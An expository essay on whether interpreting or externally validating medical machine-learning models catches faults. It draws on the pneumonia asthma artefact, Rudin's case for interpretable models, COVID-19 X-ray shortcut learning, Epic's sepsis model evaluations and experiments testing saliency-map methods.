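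A simple sum can't represent features whose effects depend on each other. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Their method first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for and keeps the highest-ranked. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs, and the final pneumonia model uses 10. One of these pairs is age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, while among the others risk rises with age.

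The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They compared it with random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The AUCs were:

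| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable models scored slightly higher on pneumonia. The table includes no neural network, but if the earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression held, one would score roughly 0.86, about the same as the best additive model.

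A doctor can read the model by adding up its terms. Suppose the starting score is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. The total of −0.85 corresponds to a risk of 30 per cent. Now suppose that asthma contributes −0.3, a figure invented for this example. The risk falls to 24 per cent, and the doctor can see which term lowered it. She can delete the term, which restores the 30 per cent, or redraw it as +0.3, which gives 37 per cent.

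The additive model had learned that asthma lowers risk. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. The curve for heart rate revealed a quirk in the records, which listed a rate of zero for some 91 per cent of patients, apparently because staff had entered zero for anyone whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

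A doctor editing the model may know that the asthma term should be positive, but she can't learn from the data how large to make it. The patients were probably all inpatients, because there were 14,199 of them, exactly the number of adult inpatients from whom Fine and colleagues derived their rule. If so, the records contain nobody whom doctors sent home, and the corrected figure is an expert's guess that no held-out test can check.

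*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lets doctors edit such curves on a screen. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The dataset covered 26,564 children, a fifth of them set aside for testing. The physician removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of 96°F, which had no physiological explanation, and smoothed out several dips at high fevers that might have led doctors to miss a sick child. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's performance for all patients or a chosen subgroup. This protects against careless changes, but the feedback would be misleading for a fault like the asthma term, because the right edit lowers the score on past patients.

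Larger models are also harder to read. The readmission data had 3,956 features, and the resulting model had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. That may help a doctor understand one prediction, but it's a poor way to find a fault in a term that affects few people.

### What inspection found, and what a trial would have found

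The case supports the explanation view because someone who read the model's rules found a danger that its test score did not reveal. But the rule looked wrong only because its readers knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. If the rule had been about a blood test whose significance was unknown, they might have taken it for a discovery. Readable models also don't guarantee careful reading, since the 1990s team had several and still missed similar problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain.

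No one inspected the neural networks either. The team inferred their fault from a different model, reasonably assuming that a network good at finding patterns would have found this one. The rule learner had exposed a pattern in the data that threatened any model trained on them. Caruana and colleagues explain the pattern by stating that intensive care lowered the death rate, but they report no test of this, and Wang and colleagues, who include Caruana, say only that researchers suspect it.

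The team could also have tested a neural network without being able to read it, by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and running the network again. A fall in the predicted risk would have exposed the problem. With 46 features, it would have been easy to repeat this stress test for each one. The results would have been harder to interpret than an additive model's curves, because in a neural network the effect of asthma can vary with the rest of the record. But the team would still have had a list of suspicious features to show a doctor.

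Supporters of the validation view can reply that nobody had validated the networks for deciding whom to admit. London wants systems tested for a stated use, and testing this one requires a trial of the admission policy. Such a trial might have found the fault, but with the invented numbers it could also have missed it. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 124 deaths against 104 about one time in six. The difference among asthmatic patients, 25 deaths against 5, would be unmistakable, but only if the researchers thought to analyse those patients separately, and only after 20 more people had died.

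The team planned a clinical trial and used what they had learned from the rules to decide which models were safe enough to include. Checking the rules first seems right. Only a trial could show whether the admission policy helped patients, but no ethics committee should approve a trial that sends asthmatic patients home because of an artefact in the records. To recognise the artefact, however, the researchers had to understand how doctors' decisions had shaped the data, which a complete account of a network's calculations would not have included.

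### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model could match opaque ones on two medical tasks. Citing this kind of result, Rudin (2018) recommended interpretable models for high-stakes decisions generally, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued, as did Babic and colleagues, that post hoc explanations can't be completely faithful. An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, so if it is as accurate as an opaque one, Rudin saw no reason to accept the opaque one for a decision about someone's health or liberty.

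Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for well-prepared tables of data whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. Interpretability can also raise accuracy, because analysts who understand a result can find mistakes in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

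She also compares COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, with a three-rule model. The simple model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for clerical errors: if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. But COMPAS is an awkward example of a complex model, since it is opaque mainly because it is secret. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it.

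Rudin's theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. A finite dataset often permits many such models, which is why very different algorithms tend to reach similar scores. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. That is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it. Rudin concedes that the search can take a lot of expertise and computing time.

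Her proposed rule takes account of this by barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule seems easy to defend even on the validation view, since it only requires one more test.

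### How far the claim reaches

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan et al., 2020) tested additive models on ten tabular datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The best had an average AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees that could combine features, while random forests averaged 0.855. On one set of intensive-care records, however, a random forest reached 0.860 and the best additive model only 0.835. *Open your black box classifier* (Lisboa, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that an interpretable model can represent any opaque classifier of tabular data without loss of performance. The intensive-care result shows that a standard readable model can perform worse than an opaque one, but it doesn't refute Lisboa's claim, because the additive models in that comparison had no pairwise terms.

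In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that the claim that there is no trade-off is empirical, so a new type of model could overturn it. As of 2026, the comparisons by Caruana and Chang are at least six years old and include no recent neural networks designed for tabular data. They are still a good reason to build a readable model and compare it with a complex one, but they can't show in advance which will perform better.

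The case is weaker for images, because single pixels mean little. Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. She reports that these were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. Grote calls this moderate interpretability, because most of the system is still a deep neural network. He thinks strongly interpretable models, such as regression models or decision trees, are unlikely to match the best networks on medical images. He also doubts that a component built into a network's last layers can be clearly distinguished from an explanation added on top.

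Grote's main example is a mammogram model that compares suspicious areas with typical ones. Its AUC was roughly seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. He points out that it's unclear how an unconstrained network would have performed, so nobody can say how much the interpretable design reduced performance. He still considers interpretable design the most promising approach in medicine, because he would choose a model that works steadily across hospitals over one that does very well in some and fails badly in others. Only tests in several hospitals can show whether interpretable models are in fact steadier.

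The claim hardly applies to text at present. The language models of 2026 write and summarise far better than any model that a person could read the way a doctor reads an additive model. A rule like Rudin's would not restrict these language models, since it applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists.

### Equally accurate models that tell different stories

Rudin takes hope from the abundance of good models, but that abundance also makes any single model harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues trained additive models on the Broward County data with several algorithms. One model had an AUC of 0.745 and showed almost no effect of race on the risk of rearrest, while another had an AUC of 0.743 and showed a strong effect. The first model's algorithm tends to use few features, and the model may have captured the same differences through other features that correlate with race.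 A reader who saw only that model might conclude that race played no part.

In one tree-based additive model fitted to the intensive-care records, the predicted risk of death dipped at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think the dips occur because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which would make them the same kind of artefact as the asthma rule. A second algorithm had the same AUC of 0.834, but its flatter curve hid the dips. But the tree-based curve isn't necessarily the true one. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225.

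Each curve still correctly describes what its own model computes. But a curve can look harmless even though the pattern remains in the data, or even elsewhere in the model. The pneumonia records also listed wheezing and chronic lung disease. An algorithm that favours few features could leave the asthma curve flat and attribute much of the effect to those two features. A doctor who checked only the asthma curve would then approve a model whose predictions would still lead to many asthmatic patients being sent home.

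## COVID-19 X-ray and sepsis models tested at new hospitals

Other hospitals' records may share the asthma pattern, but some shortcuts exist only in the places that supplied a model's training data. In 2020, dozens of studies presented neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated whether such networks had learned to recognise the disease or only the collection an image came from.

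### A dataset that gave the answer away

COVID-19 was new, so developers had few X-rays of patients with it. Many took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind. All its positive images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays, which curators had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. Nearly all its negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital.

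Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the diagnosis, whether it is in the patients' lungs, the lettering on the image, or how close the shoulders are to the top edge. A held-out test can't distinguish these possibilities, because its images come from the same two sources.

The team also built a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave and colleagues report these average AUCs:

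| Training images | Held-out images | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first group of networks fell from an AUC of 0.99 to 0.76. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, they lost about half of their performance above chance. The networks trained on the Valencia images lost even more, although the team had expected those images to contain fewer shortcuts. The Valencia images came from one region, but the positive and negative ones came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

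A fall in AUC doesn't prove that a network relied on shortcuts. The images from scientific papers probably showed clear signs of disease, whereas many Valencia patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test and may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers ran two further tests, neither of which required looking inside a network. To allow for the difference in labelling, they retrained the Valencia networks, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external AUC was still only 0.74. They also tried simpler models, in case the large networks were unusually prone to shortcuts, and found a similar fall in AUC.

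### What the networks had used

The team made saliency maps to find out which shortcuts the networks relied on. Some highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely look at any of these for signs of COVID-19.

The team then trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. In this method, one network alters images while another is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. The alterations changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class, so the alterations included most of the features those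 classifiers relied on.

Both methods only suggest what a network uses, so the researchers also edited images by hand. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. For the negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. For the positive image, it fell only from above 99.99 per cent to about 99 per cent, so the network had used more than the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1 in 100.

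External validation had shown that the networks performed much worse at other hospitals, but a developer cannot tell from a lower AUC what to repair. The researchers used saliency maps to find possible causes, then stress-tested the networks with these edits, which confirmed some of those causes.

A developer who saw only the highlighted letters might crop them out, but the results suggest that the network could still use the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and Janizek mainly advise that each hospital contribute both positive and negative images (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). A network then gains much less from recognising the hospital. This advice concerns how developers assemble their data, and someone could have given it without seeing the maps.

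### Whether the explanations would have raised the alarm

DeGrave and colleagues cite six earlier publications in which developers trained models on such combined data. Three have "explainable" or "interpretability" in their titles, so their developers had evidently considered how to explain the models, and still published them. This is only weak evidence about explanations in general, since the methods varied and a more sceptical reader might have drawn different conclusions from the same pictures. But it suggests that explanations don't reliably help people notice a problem when they have just seen an excellent test score.

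Individual maps can look reassuring. When the journal version appeared in 2021, Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a model might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images." An auditor who counted the highlighted markers in a hundred maps would probably have become suspicious even without an external test, but couldn't have told from the count how much accuracy the network would lose at another hospital.

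According to the Allen School, the researchers already suspected that the networks would learn shortcuts because they knew how developers had put the datasets together. This suspicion didn't depend on explaining or testing the networks, and anyone could have formed it from the description of the data in the original publications.

Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both differences in a widely used open collection of COVID-19 images, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A dataset that passes these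 tests may still contain shortcuts that researchers didn't think to test for.

### An earlier warning from pneumonia

Researchers in 2020 had good reason to expect this problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York, then tested them on X-rays from a third American hospital system, in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent at each of the other two.

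A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled figure was higher because telling the two hospitals apart also raised it. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80 per cent of the other images from the NIH. A program that ignored the patient and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore correctly rank about 73 per cent of pairs made up of one pneumonia image and one other image. Nearly all the remaining pairs would be ties, which count as half. When Zech and colleagues evaluated such a program, its AUC was 0.861.

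A network that the team trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To check whether pneumonia detectors used the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the networks did better on held-out images from those hospitals than networks trained on balanced data, but they had no advantage on images from Indiana. The researchers found the shortcut by changing the training data, without needing an explanation of any network.

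The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, far below its 0.931 on held-out data. The networks trained on a single hospital reached only 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so pooling the data may have produced a better network even though it also produced a misleading test score. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to tell whether pooling helped. With so few cases, it is also only weakly reassuring that neither single-hospital network did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the NIH network in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so its performance could have either declined seriously or improved.

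### Equal scores from different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently under other conditions. Suppose one network detects COVID-19 from the lungs and another from the lettering on the X-rays, and both have an AUC of 0.99 on held-out images. Covering the lettering wouldn't change the first network's score but could reduce the second's to chance. The original held-out score can't show what either network has learned, and adding more held-out images from the same source would make the score more precise without helping to distinguish the networks.

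This abundance of good models, which made Rudin hopeful about finding a simple one, also means that a developer who follows published directions may get a different model from the one the researchers tested. DeGrave told Physics World that researchers often publish directions for building a model without the model itself, and that randomness in training can produce "a whole range of models" from those directions.

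The COVID-19 results show some of this range. The team trained each kind of network five times. For the mixed-source networks, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.006 on held-out images but 0.04 on the Valencia images. Judged only by their held-out scores, the five networks would have seemed nearly interchangeable. Some of the variation may have come from the data, because the team also divided the images differently each time.

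### The Epic sepsis model

The COVID-19 networks probably had little effect on patients, since doctors mostly diagnosed the disease with laboratory tests. But hundreds of hospitals used the sepsis-prediction model that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital alerts staff when a score passes a chosen threshold.

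Epic's own evaluations of its sepsis model had given AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues independently evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, reported an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but caught only a third of the patients who developed sepsis.

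On a ward with 100 such patients, about seven would develop sepsis. The model would flag 18 patients, two of whom would have sepsis, and miss the other five sepsis cases. Staff who answered every alert would find sepsis about one time in eight, and might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

The sepsis model also performed poorly in some tests outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations, so at worst it ranked patients no better than chance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also lists, among evaluations with poor results, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model at two county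 emergency departments.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they learn little from a score that rises after the order. Another is that Epic compared the predictions with non-clinical labels for sepsis.

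This first version was a logistic regression, so, like the COMPAS score, it was opaque to outsiders mainly because the company kept it private. A doctor who could read its weights might have objected to the one for antibiotics, as the 1990s team objected to the rule about asthma. But she couldn't have learned from the weights that the model would miss two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. Displaying the factors behind each patient's score wouldn't have helped much either, because staff are most likely to read them when an alert appears, and most of the patients who developed sepsis never triggered one.

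### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many decision trees, which each hospital trains on local records using inputs such as vital signs, laboratory values and nurses' assessments. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

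Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, using predictions the model had made while in use. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
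| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version of Epic's sepsis model had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. The more accurate model is also harder to interpret, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's form, because Epic also changed the training data and the definition of sepsis.

The thresholds matter as much as the AUCs. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would have received fewer alerts, but the model would have caught less than 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Among 1,000 visits at Michigan, 41 would involve sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the model would flag 25 of these, along with about 163 visits without sepsis.

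The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so these figures exclude people who developed sepsis before then. Those people made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of the hospital's cases rather than 60 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. For the AUCs in the table, the researchers judged each visit as a whole. When they judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Staff at the four sites would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts about the same patient, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

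A warning is also useless if the doctor has already acted, so Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, whereas the old version had performed poorly in this comparison. This is good evidence that the new version can give doctors information they don't yet have. The researchers did not measure whether using it improved survival.

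### What a test at another hospital cannot settle

An external test is most informative if the new hospital lacks the shortcuts in the training data, but testers rarely know whether it does. DeGrave and colleagues found that in both of their datasets, networks could identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use it and still pass the external test. The team concludes that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease, and that explanation should be required before clinical use.

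The evidence for the first conclusion is incomplete because it shows that the shortcut was available at both places, but not how much the COVID-19 classifiers used it. The second conclusion goes further than the experiments support, because the team discovered by training and testing more networks that these shortcuts were available. A hospital could also check for shortcuts directly, for example by comparing the classifier's performance on men and women. Explanations can suggest which comparisons to make if they describe the model accurately, but researchers dispute whether they do.

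Using features outside the lungs may not always be a fault. A network might infer from an X-ray that a patient is old and raise the predicted risk because COVID-19 is more common in older patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that such an association isn't necessarily wrong, only unexpected and hidden. But the doctor already knows the patient's age, and she will count it twice if she treats the output as independent evidence from the lungs.

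Success at one hospital is also limited evidence about the next. At the four sites in Wong and colleagues' study, the sepsis model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at large specialist hospitals, where cases tend to begin later and be more complicated. Because each site had adjusted the model to its own records, the study in effect tested four related models. It didn't show how the unadjusted version would perform, and a fifth hospital would have to train and test its own.

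A model that passed its test may become less accurate as patients and medical practice change, which is called drift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Tests done before the pandemic could not have included COVID-19 patients. Staff who knew that the model relied on fever could have predicted the problem, but others would have had to notice the extra alerts.

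Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, but report that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 61 per cent of American hospitals using predictive models said they had evaluated them on local data for accuracy, and 44 per cent for bias. To test a model carefully, a hospital can first run it silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, so that the scores can't influence treatment. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model this way, but the four sites depended on the alerts for patient care.

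Monitoring is harder once staff can see the alerts. The usual research definition of sepsis requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, a patient with failing organs but no infection may be recorded as having sepsis, and the false alarm will look like a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. But all four health systems already used alerts from the old version, so their earlier rates may have contained the same error.

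## Experiments on whether explanations describe the model

DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays to check what their saliency maps suggested. Few people who read an explanation can make such a check, so most depend on the method that produced it. Since 2018, researchers have tested several of these methods on models they already knew something about. They knew, for instance, that a model had learned nothing, or that it relied on a label they had planted.

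### How three common methods work

An image classifier gives each possible class a score, and a gradient saliency map shows how sensitive one of these scores is to each pixel. To make the map, software calculates the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ, where S is the score of the chosen class. This is the rate at which S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The map usually highlights the pixels with the largest gradients, ignoring their signs. For the linear model S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradients are 3 and 0.5 whatever the input. In a neural network, they differ from image to image and describe only the effect of very small changes.

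A gradient can be close to zero even for a pixel that matters, because the score may have levelled off. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the real one, then multiplying the average by the difference between the real and blank images. A simpler variant, gradient × input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and highlights regions rather than single pixels.

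LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of a case, for example by switching some features off, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original case. The explanation consists of the coefficients of this linear model, which is the kind of simple function that Babic and colleagues object to.

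Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time, recording how much each addition changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders. An exact calculation for the 46 features of the pneumonia data would have to consider about 70 trillion subsets, so SHAP, the usual method, estimates the values. A model also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in values from a baseline, typically other cases in the training data.

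### Correct calculations that disagree

Suppose a model recommends admission (output 1) if a patient's blood test or heart tracing is abnormal, or if both are, and outputs 0 otherwise. This patient has both abnormalities, and the baseline patient has neither.

If the blood test comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the tracing then adds nothing. If the tracing comes first, the reverse happens. Averaging the two orders gives each result a Shapley value of 0.5. But changing either result alone to normal leaves the output at 1, because the other is still abnormal, so each result contributes 0 when measured by removal.

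LIME can produce either answer, or something in between. There are only four possible patients, with outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0. If LIME weights all four equally, the linear model gives each result a coefficient of 0.5. If it halves a patient's weight for each result that differs from this patient's, the coefficients fall to one third, and they approach 0 as the weight concentrates on the most similar patients. The doctor would probably never see the weighting setting that determines the coefficients.

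All of these calculations are correct. Shapley values divide the credit for the recommendation, while removal shows whether the recommendation would stay the same if one result changed. A doctor who suspects that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples needs to know what removal shows. She would be wrong to take the 0.5 to mean that a normal blood test would weaken the case for admission.

### Replacing a network's weights with random numbers

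A method may also fail to describe the model at all. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change when the weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. After each stage they made new maps of the same images and compared them with the original maps. They did the same with smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

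The team measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two were rank correlations, with and without the signs of the pixel values, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch for brightness and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM, because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. Both methods multiply by the image itself, so the bird's outline remains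 even when the numbers multiplying it are random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might carry the label 7. Their network memorised the labels of more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still produced a map that highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero. The map would have looked like a sensible explanation, although the network could not recognise a zero.

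The researchers compared the failed methods to an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People expect a classifier to rely on the object, so an outline of the object seems to confirm that it did.

### What the randomisation test can miss

Critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but questioned whether the test measures this. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that an image of a digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct map of the trained network would highlight the digit, and so might a correct map of a random network, since even untrained networks respond to shapes. The two maps could therefore match even if the method was sound. To avoid this, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso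 and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. The plain gradient passed too, which led them to suspect that the test is too weak to show which method is better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a useless method can score very well. A method that draws random dots gets the best possible result, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. The researchers also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in both maps.

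Binder and colleagues then tried an occlusion test, which covers the supposedly important parts of an image and measures how far the model's score falls. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. But an image with blurred patches is unlike anything in the training data, which may itself lower the score. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) evaluates its own maps with remove-and-retrain, a test that avoids this problem by deleting the highlighted pixels from the training images and training new classifiers on what remains. A large drop in accuracy shows that the pixels carried useful information, though not necessarily that the original network used it.

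The randomisation test is therefore most useful for catching a method that ignores the weights, provided the right map for the task would change when the weights are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and found that randomising the weights changed the maps greatly. This is good evidence that the maps depend on the classifier, but it doesn't show that they would help anyone find a fault in it.

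### Planting a shortcut and asking whether anyone would notice

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied fault-finding directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building models with known faults. They used X-rays of children's hands sorted by bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs sorted by breed. In each training set, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

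They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They took images that a model had placed in other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class.

The researchers used SSIM to compare maps from four gradient methods. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the faulty hand models, maps of tagged X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who already suspected the tag could therefore have used the maps to support that suspicion. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

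The maps also gave false alarms, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a model uses the tag. When the team gave tagged X-rays to normal models, which ignored the tag, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs it was 0.73 to 0.81.

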